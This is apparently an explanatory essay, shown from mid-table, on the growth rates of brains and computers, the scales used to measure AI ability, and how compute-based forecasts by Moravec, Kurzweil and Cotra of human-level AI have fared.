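| DNA read per dollar, 2015–2022 | 5 years | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| DNA read per dollar, 2007–2011 | 4 months | 3 | 0.17 |

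The fastest of these rates is more than five million times the slowest. The first row fits Hawking's comparison best, since he was talking about inherited intelligence, but even that figure is unstable. At the rate Gingerich calculated for a single generation, brain volume would double in about 1,100 years, which would cut the ratio from 950,000 to 550.

### The gap at the start

For dating the moment when machines overtake people, the ratio turns out to matter very little. The time until the crossing date is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap. A machine that starts at M₀ and doubles every T years therefore reaches a fixed benchmark B after

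t = T × log₂(B/M₀).

Here B/M₀ is the gap at the start. If the benchmark also grows, doubling every S years, the gap closes by only 1/T − 1/S doublings a year, and the formula becomes

t = log₂(B/M₀) / (1/T − 1/S).

Suppose a machine has a millionth of the brain's capacity and doubles every two years. If brain capacity doubles every 1.9 million years, the machine catches up in 39.9 years. If brain capacity doubles every 1,100 years, the machine catches up less than a month later. Both biological rates are practically zero compared with the machine's 0.5 doublings per year, so a forecaster could assume that brains do not change and get almost the same date.

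An error in the estimated gap matters far more. Each factor of ten adds 3.3 doublings, which take 6.6 years at two years per doubling. The computing power used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that rate 3.3 doublings take 17 months. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many factors of ten, so the gap can easily be the largest source of error in the projected date.

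To measure a gap at all, a forecaster has to put the machine and the person on one scale.

### Scales without a true zero

Brain volume and transistor counts are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. IQ is measured on an interval scale, where only differences have meaning. No score stands for zero intelligence, and test publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 by convention. A rise from 100 to 115 looks like 15% growth, but if publishers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same rise would be from 500 to 600 and look like 20%. Celsius is also an interval scale, so 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. "Doubling intelligence" is therefore undefined on the IQ scale, and no doubling time can be calculated for it.

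One way round this is to count something that has a zero, as Hawking did with the bits in human DNA. In his 2001 reply, Kurzweil put the genome at 800 million bytes, or about 23 million without its repeated sequences, which made it smaller than Microsoft Word. He thought the brain was millions of times more complex than the genome, because the genome only specifies how to start the wiring and the brain then organises itself. If he is right, growth in genetic information is a poor guide to growth in what brains can do.

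Indexes of AI ability have no natural zero either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. Only the difference C − D counts, so adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues had to pick a zero, and gave that value to the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, which is 66% higher. Moving the zero down by one unit would make GPT-5 only 40% higher, with no change in what either model can do.

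The shape of the growth depends on the unit too. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, along a fairly straight line. Ho and colleagues also found that they could predict METR's time horizons reasonably well (R² = 0.85) from the same index:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

At a steady 0.55 units a year, this formula multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6 every year, a doubling about every four months. The same progress is therefore linear on the index and exponential in time horizon. On Epoch AI's rescaled version of the index, the leading score has also risen linearly, by 14 points a year since September 2024. Someone who compared that rise with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute might conclude that AI is getting poor returns, but could conclude the opposite by using time horizons for much the same models.

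Changing the unit can change a growth rate, but it cannot change which of two competitors is ahead. Stretching or shifting a scale keeps everything on it in the same order, so a machine that passes a person on one version of the scale passes the person on every version, on the same date. Finding that date requires a test that both the machine and the person can take.

### What ten times the computing power buys

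Chess is such a test, with a long record. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares computing power, an input measure, with output measures in chess and four other fields.

| Field | Measure of output | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
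| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average temperature error | 0.33 °F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Share of wells that find oil | 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, a steady gain took an exponential increase in computing power. The US weather agency NOAA increased its computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power, that 2.8-degree improvement, which cut the error roughly in half, takes about 300 million times as much computing power, or 28 doublings.

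One reason a biological rate and a hardware rate cannot be compared directly is that the computation a task needs can grow much faster than the detail or depth of the result. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions makes eight times as many boxes to calculate. A chess program that considers ten possible moves at each turn has 10,000 sequences to examine four turns ahead and a million at six.

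The chess and Go results look worse than they are because Elo is an interval scale, on which differences in rating correspond to expected results. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about four. Measured in odds, a tenfold increase in computing brought a fourfold increase in playing strength, so exponential growth in computing produced exponential growth in strength. No similar conversion makes the weather figures look better, because an error in degrees has a true zero, and half as many degrees is half the error. Weather forecasting is therefore the better example of poor returns.

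It is less clear how much of the improvement came from computing power. Programs and satellites improved over the same decades as computers, so a regression on computing power alone includes the effects of those other improvements in its estimate. Thompson and colleagues point to experiments instead. NOAA, for example, tests the value of faster machines by letting a forecast run for two hours rather than one. The builders of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. This is good evidence that more computing power helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of the improvement.

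The protein result rests on only five data points, and the BP result has a different problem. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold in 21 years, which should have added about 11 percentage points a year to its drilling success rate. But Thompson and colleagues also estimate that drilling became harder, which would have lowered the success rate by 14 points a year if computing had stayed fixed. The two figures imply that BP's success rate fell by about 60 points over the period, which is hard to believe.

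More recent data on language models show a similar pattern. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that each tenfold increase in training compute added about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, once models were large enough to beat guessing. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, with more scatter. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the size of these gains depends on the tests as much as on the models.

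Time horizons have no such limit. Ho and colleagues studied three families of Meta's Llama models, each with one training recipe at several sizes, and found that ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability. By their conversion, this roughly quadruples the time horizon.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. Since 2018, OpenAI's research compute has grown at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the time horizon. OpenAI's own spending projections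 show growth slowing from about 2028. Under those projections, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The 2033 date already looks too late. METR's horizon reached about 40 hours this autumn, and at its recent pace it will reach a working month in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The horizon has also been doubling every 3.6 months while training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so something besides compute is contributing. Compute has not stalled, however, so this does not show that the horizon could keep rising at the same pace if it did. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute, not labour, limits research, so their forecast excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed up the work on their own.

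### Better algorithms

Better algorithms are the main improvement that a hardware rate leaves out, so a comparison based on chips can underestimate progress in computing. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, with 480 specialised processors that examined 200 million positions a second. A later experiment, which Thompson and colleagues cite, found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary PC sold in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory.

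Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes to reach the same result. For image recognition, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an estimated halving time of about nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. For language models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching GPT-2 took one seven-hundredth as much training compute in 2026 as in 2019, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. It also lists estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year, the last two for the whole process of building a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6, but results from their three model families ranged from no gain to 50 times a year.

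Even the bottom of the usual range, doubling every year, is twice as fast as Moore's law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies the yearly growth in training compute (about 4.5 times) by the gain in efficiency and finds that "effective" compute grows more than tenfold a year. Including improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning, raises the figure above thirtyfold.

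That multiplication assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a period in which Moore's law would have produced about a 45-fold gain. They then removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they had increased it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects, because some of them overlapped.

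Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, 29 times less to reach a better one, and by extrapolation about 77 times less at the scale of the largest models of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

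The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Algorithms seem to improve every year that budgets grow when they are compared with an LSTM, even if nobody invents anything, but the same years may show no progress when the baseline is an early Transformer. If large gains in efficiency appear only at large scale, a slowdown in computing would also slow both factors in the "effective compute" calculation. The experiments used networks of at most 29 million adjustable parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading models, so the exact figures for large models are uncertain.

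The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, according to studies cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. These figures partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and the training of small models to imitate large ones. By comparison, Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a forecast based only on computing capacity would have been too low by nearly half.

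### When only part of a job speeds up

The limit on what extra processor cores can do for a program applies to any job. A project that is 90% computing and 10% meetings, deliveries and decisions becomes only ten times faster if the computing becomes a million times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the job that speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | Overall gain if it is a million times faster |
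|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 999 times |

If computing makes up 90% of a job, going from a tenfold to a million-fold improvement in computing less than doubles the overall gain. This is part of what happened in drug discovery, where screening became very cheap but patient trials did not.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI research. AI might write the code and still have to wait for human judgement, data, or experiments that occupy thousands of chips. Some improvements also have a low limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. The researchers estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing, if each extra unit of capability on Epoch AI's index made research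 at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per unit has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising.

The formula assumes that the job stays the same, but people change the job when part of it gets faster. When computing improved, AI companies mostly trained bigger models rather than training the same ones faster. The share p can also grow. Once 90% of a job takes almost no time, automating nine-tenths of the rest raises the total speedup from about 10 times to about 100. A bottleneck can therefore keep the total gain small for years, and the gain can then jump when the bottleneck is removed, so extrapolating from the slow years can underestimate later progress.

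### People who use the same machines

What people can do has changed enormously since they began to write, even though their genes have barely changed, because they learn from one another, build tools and divide up work. Rising test scores and longer lives both came from changes in surroundings. The growth rate of brain volume is therefore the wrong rate to compare with that of computers. In Carrell's report of the *Focus* interview, Hawking wanted "biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones", which treats the contest as one between a computer and an unaided brain.

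People can also use the machines that are supposed to overtake them, and Go provides a record of how they do so. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used a Go program to estimate who would control each point on the board, added a stone at random, and observed which areas changed together. They say a position has high "tension" if many unsettled areas depend on one another, so that one move affects several fights.

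Tension in professional games was roughly flat until 2007 and began to rise after 2008, when a new generation of Go programs appeared. It peaked in 2016–2019, after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the leading professional Lee Sedol, and has since settled above its earlier level. Higher tension doesn't necessarily indicate greater skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce even more. But in the distance between moves and the number of captures, today's professionals resemble the programs, not beginners. Professionals are still less accurate than the programs, making more mistakes as fights accumulate while the programs make few throughout. People therefore seem to have learned to enter positions that remain harder for them than for a machine.

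Chess programs have improved much faster than human players since overtaking them, even though the players learn from the programs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program passed the best human rating in 2006, with 2902 points against Kasparov's 2851. The best program had gained another 656 points by 2020. Magnus Carlsen raised the human record by 31 points, to 2882, in 2014, and AI Impacts thinks that human players would probably have reached a lower peak without chess programs to learn from. Different organisations rate people and programs, so the levels are only roughly comparable, but that cannot explain such a large difference in progress.

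Unlike chess players in a match, most people can use a computer while they work, so the practical question is whether a person with a computer adds anything to the computer alone. Kurzweil expected the human share to shrink. Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, he argued that a mind joined to machines would eventually be more than 99.999% non-biological. A growth rate for brains provides no evidence for or against this forecast of what people will contribute.

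### How wide is the human range?

A steady trend can also look sudden when people measure it against human performance. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019, according to Thompson and colleagues. At that rate, a program rated 800 points below the world champion, which would score about 1% against the champion, would be about 400 points behind after eleven years and score 9%. It would score 50% after another eleven years and 91% eleven years after that. Someone who saw only the results would notice little change for the first decade and then see the program quickly overtake the champion, even though its rating rose at a constant rate.

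AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of normal progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years.

In chess, the range of human skill is narrow only near the top, although the game is often cited as an example of how narrow that range is. Programs played at about a beginner's level, roughly 800 points, when they first played full games in 1957, and AI Impacts counts 49 years from that level to the best human rating. At the average pace, programs would cover the range from professional level, about 2200, to Carlsen's record in only about 18 years. Programs improved faster at Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the game. In 2006 the best programs could play like a strong amateur on a small board. Ten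 years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and its successor AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5135, compared with 3800 for the human champion in Thompson and colleagues' analysis.

METR's time horizon grew from the length of an errand to the length of a small project in the 20 months to November 2026. Under Moore's law, transistor counts would less than double in that time.

### A lasting difference in growth rates

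With all these corrections made, the comparison still has a good mathematical defence. If the machine doubles every T years and the benchmark every S years, their ratio after t years is

M/B = (M₀/B₀) × 2^(t(1/T − 1/S)).

Whenever T is shorter than S, the exponent grows without limit, and the machine eventually passes the benchmark from any starting point. The size of the initial gap hardly seems to matter. A machine that starts out a trillion times worse than a fixed benchmark and doubles every two years catches up in about 80 years. If Hawking and Kurzweil were both wrong about the brain's capacity by a factor of a thousand, the date of overtaking would move by about 20 years.

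The defence works only if three conditions hold. First, M and B must measure the same quantity, so transistors can't be compared with brain volume. Second, the machine's growth must continue until it reaches the benchmark. A limit on that growth doesn't matter if it is above the benchmark, as it evidently is in chess, where the best program in 2021 was rated 665 points above the human record. Third, output must keep rising as input rises.

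This last condition is weaker than it may appear. If each doubling of output takes 20 doublings of computing power, output still grows exponentially, at one-twentieth the rate. If output gains the same amount from each doubling of computing power, it grows linearly, and even linear growth eventually passes any fixed benchmark.

Linear growth does not stay ahead of sustained exponential growth, however slow the exponential growth is. Imagine a machine whose output starts at 10 and gains 10 a year, and a society whose output starts at 100 and grows by 1% a year. The machine takes the lead after about ten years, and the society takes it back after about 360. So if machines improve linearly on the scale in question, it can matter in the long run whether people's progress is treated as zero or as slow. To keep up its linear gains for that long, the machine would also need three and a half centuries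 of exponential growth in computing power, which no budget could support.

When the conditions hold, we can conclude that machines will eventually overtake people, but we cannot estimate when from the growth rates alone. Suppose machines are behind by a factor of between a thousand and a billion, and computing power doubles every 1.5 to 2.5 years. If output doubles whenever computing power does, machines catch up in 15 to 75 years. If each doubling of output takes two doublings of computing power, they catch up in 30 to 150 years, so the longest estimate is ten times the shortest.

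## Forecasts that date human-level AI from the computing power of the brain

Forecasting when machines will overtake people requires an estimate of how far behind they are, and some forecasters base that estimate on the brain's computing power. They estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then extend the trend in computing power to find the year when computers will reach that speed. The best-known forecasts of this kind are by Moravec, Kurzweil, and Ajeya Cotra, who made hers several years before she forecast METR's time horizon.

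### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work. By his estimate, a human retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

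1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this estimate against chess. He rated Deep Blue's chess processing at about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

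Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second within a decade, but doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do. He therefore asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. In 1998 an AI program could typically use about 500 million instructions a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ from there takes 17.6 doublings, which gives 2016 at 12 months per doubling, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at two years. Moravec himself forecast that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ before 2030.

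Moravec also argued that capable software would follow. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI programs stayed at about a million instructions a second, because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Their power then began to double every year, and programs could soon recognise speech and drive cars across the country. Moravec concluded that hardware had been holding AI back. He expected machines to match even the strongest human skills, which he listed as movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within half a century, or by about 2048.

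### Kurzweil's thousand dollars

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 1997, about $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could do 2 billion such calculations a second. Kurzweil assumed that this speed would double every year and so reach the brain's level after 23 doublings, in 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶ and still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020.

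Kurzweil gave a later date, 2029, for human-level AI. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test that year by convincing judges in a typed conversation that it was human. He allowed the extra years for developing the software, which he expected to come largely from studying the brain. In his 2001 reply to Hawking, he predicted that researchers would finish reverse-engineering the brain within thirty years.

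Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's. That is a difference of 7.6 doublings, or about 15 years if computing power doubles every two years. Much of the difference comes from Kurzweil's assumption that each connection between neurons performs 200 calculations a second. Most neurons fire far less often than that, perhaps once a second on average.

### How many operations does the brain need?

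*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares four ways of estimating the answer. Carlsmith puts most weight on counting the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

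Carlsmith gives less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because other regions of the brain may work differently. A third method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. The fourth, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses the rate at which parts of the brain exchange information. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

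Carlsmith cites an Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 10¹³ operations a second per $1,000. The table extends that figure by assuming it doubles every two years.

| Operations a second | Year when $1,000 buys them |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough, according to Carlsmith) | 2033 |
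| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2040 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 2047 |
| 10²¹ | 2073 |

The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans four powers of ten, or about 13 doublings, which take about 27 years. The date when hardware matches the brain would be uncertain by that much even if hardware improved steadily.

Carlsmith warns that these figures do not show when AI will match people, because somebody also has to create the software. In machine learning that means training a system, which takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

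### From running a brain to training one

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to *train* a transformative model. By her definition, this is a single AI model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's summary of her draft report lists six estimates, which Cotra called biological anchors, of the training required with 2020 methods.

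| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Weight | Year reached at Cotra's assumed pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2032 |
| Brain-like network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2042 |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 2044 |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2048 |
| Brain-like network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2055 |
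| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2065 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. It ranges from a second to about 17 minutes in the short version, from 17 minutes to 12 days in the medium one, and from 12 days to 32 years in the long one. Cotra considered the horizon's length the largest uncertainty in her model.

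Three trends determine when a developer can afford the training. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that budgets would double every two years after 2025. Taking 2.5 years for algorithms, the doublings add up:

1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year,

which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times as large. That is 36.5 doublings, or 28 years, which gives 2048.

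The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each anchor. The calculation is simpler than Cotra's model, in which spending rose faster before 2025 and all three trends had limits. For example, budgets could not exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Her model gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

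She soon brought the date forward. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her reasons were that less capable AI might be transformative, that short-horizon training might be enough, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. Her median has since moved to the early 2030s, though for a somewhat less demanding milestone. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development to the original model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

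### Does the brain provide a benchmark at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked the whole approach in a 2021 fictional dialogue in which he argues with Moravec and Open Philanthropy, among others. According to MIRI's summary, the dialogue concludes that methods like Cotra's "aren't informative" about when human-level AI will arrive.

Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only of the first. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but engineers will use a different design. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy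 differently. They also use computation differently, so in his view matching the brain's operations is no more informative than matching its power consumption.

Yudkowsky added that estimates of the computing power required will tend to be too high if they are based on current methods, because researchers keep finding methods that need less. He also mentioned the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasts always put AI thirty years away, as Cotra's did in 2020. Yudkowsky gave few dates himself. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, mentions that he had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

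Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's model gives a soft upper limit rather than a precise date. He argued that by the time developers can afford to train a huge network by brute force, someone will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. In his view, the cheaper methods Yudkowsky pointed to would make AI arrive earlier but wouldn't make the estimate useless. Yudkowsky had already objected to the idea of an upper limit in the dialogue, because brute force might not work at all, however much computing power developers used.

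Cotra had also argued in her report that her dates could be too late if researchers found methods that needed less computing power. But she treated the result as a central estimate, because data, testing or regulation might cause delays.

Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with energy. He argued that AI had improved as it used more computation and had begun to recognise images and speech when its computing power was approaching that of brains, whereas its abilities had no similar link to energy use. Later estimates by Ho and colleagues support part of this argument, since they imply that ten times the training compute roughly quadruples the time horizon. But that relationship comes from measuring AI models, so a forecaster can use it without any figure for the brain. It also does not show how much computation human-level performance would take.

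Yudkowsky proposed checking Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms improve against the past. He argued that if they improve as slowly as she assumed, the methods of 2006 should have been enough to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which he thought absurd. Cotra answered that running an old program on a larger computer would not be a fair test, because her estimates allow a strong team a few years to develop a program for that computer. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computing power. Her definition is reasonable but hard to check, because nobody has carried out such a project.

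### The hardware predictions

Moravec's forecast of processing speed was accurate. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $999, performs about 56 trillion 32-bit operations a second and more than 100 trillion at 16 bits. Home computers therefore reached 10¹⁴ operations a second before 2030, though the $999 price covers only the graphics card.

Moravec also thought a brain-like machine would need 100 million megabytes of memory, because computers had long come with about a megabyte for every million instructions a second. The card has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of that, so $1,000 still does not buy as much memory as he thought necessary.

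Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too early. The same card appeared about five years after his date, and at 16-bit precision it falls short of 10¹⁶ operations a second by a factor of roughly 50 to 100. Even at 4-bit precision, with the hardware skipping zeros, the shortfall is more than fivefold. If computing power doubles every two years, a 50-fold shortfall takes 11 years to make up.

Cotra's forecasts of budgets and computing prices were close, according to Alexander, who uses a 2025 comparison by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Her main error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%, or tripled. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected. The 3.6-fold figure is higher than the 2.5-fold growth implied by Cotra's long-run assumptions,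 presumably because she expected spending to rise rapidly before 2025.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years for her forecast, because researchers can improve performance on a narrow, well-defined task more easily than they can improve a general system. Later work found faster gains at the frontier of AI than on such old and easy tasks. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

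### The capability predictions

AI systems can now finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and some that take a working week. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and they have proved famous conjectures that had been open for generations. But OpenAI's and METR's results show that they are still unreliable at research. Robots remain well behind people at everyday physical work in unfamiliar places.

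This fits the order that Moravec predicted. He described human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement and hand-eye coordination among the peaks. Computers have now largely matched people at theorem proving, but people are still better at some of the abilities he placed on the peaks. He expected computers to match those by about 2048, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

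Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The bet's rules require the machine to pass as human in two-hour interviews with several judges, which is much harder than passing in a short chat.

Cotra's milestone, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, has not yet been reached, so nobody can say when it will arrive. Alexander calls her original date implausible because most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That comparison shows how far opinion has moved, but the current forecasts could also be wrong.

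Growth in effective compute tests Cotra's lifetime anchor, which had a median estimate of 10²⁸ operations in 2020 terms. Starting from GPT-3 and growing 10.7-fold a year, training would have reached that level by about 2024, but transformative AI did not follow. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, so the result hardly counts against her model as a whole, though it does count against the expectation that an AI would learn as efficiently as a child.

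Yudkowsky also predicted that if developers scaled up GPT-3's design to the size of a brain, its performance would level off not far above GPT-3's, at about what GPT-4 might achieve. Today's leading models still use the same basic kind of network and are far better than GPT-4, which suggests that he was too pessimistic about the design. This is not a clean test, because developers now also train models to reason step by step. Alexander considers this change too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Some of Alexander's critics disagree, because this training let AI improve quickly without a matching increase in the size of models.

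Alexander nonetheless credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI before 2050. Yudkowsky reasoned that either current methods would succeed soon or researchers would have decades to find better ones, and so far current methods have been succeeding.

### Right method or cancelling errors?

If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Moravec's date will look impressive, but two of his assumptions were wrong in opposite directions. He underestimated how much computation human-level AI would take, although he expected developers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own processors, or about 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human-like robot. Such a computer could train GPT-3 in about five weeks, but it would need over thirty years to train the largest AI models of 2025, which took more than 10²⁶ operations.

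Moravec also underestimated how much anyone would pay for computers for AI. Companies now spend billions of dollars on them because they can train a model once and sell its work to millions of people. He had noted that robots, unlike animals, can copy what they learn from one machine to another, but he did not apply this to his argument about price. The larger budgets paid for the extra computation, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

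Kurzweil's 2029 date could also prove about right, but little of that would be due to his hardware forecast. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years from the card's 2025 figure, $1,000 in 2029 would still buy, at 16-bit precision, less than a tenth of the computing power he estimated for the brain. He also expected the software to come largely from studying the brain, whereas today's models learn mostly from text and from practice on tasks.

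Moravec in 1998, Kurzweil in 1999 and Cotra in 2020 each forecast human-level AI about thirty years ahead. If it arrives in 2030, someone who had always answered "thirty years", as in Platt's joke, would have been right in 2000 and increasingly wrong after that. An accurate forecast from the late 1990s is therefore only weak evidence for the calculation behind it.

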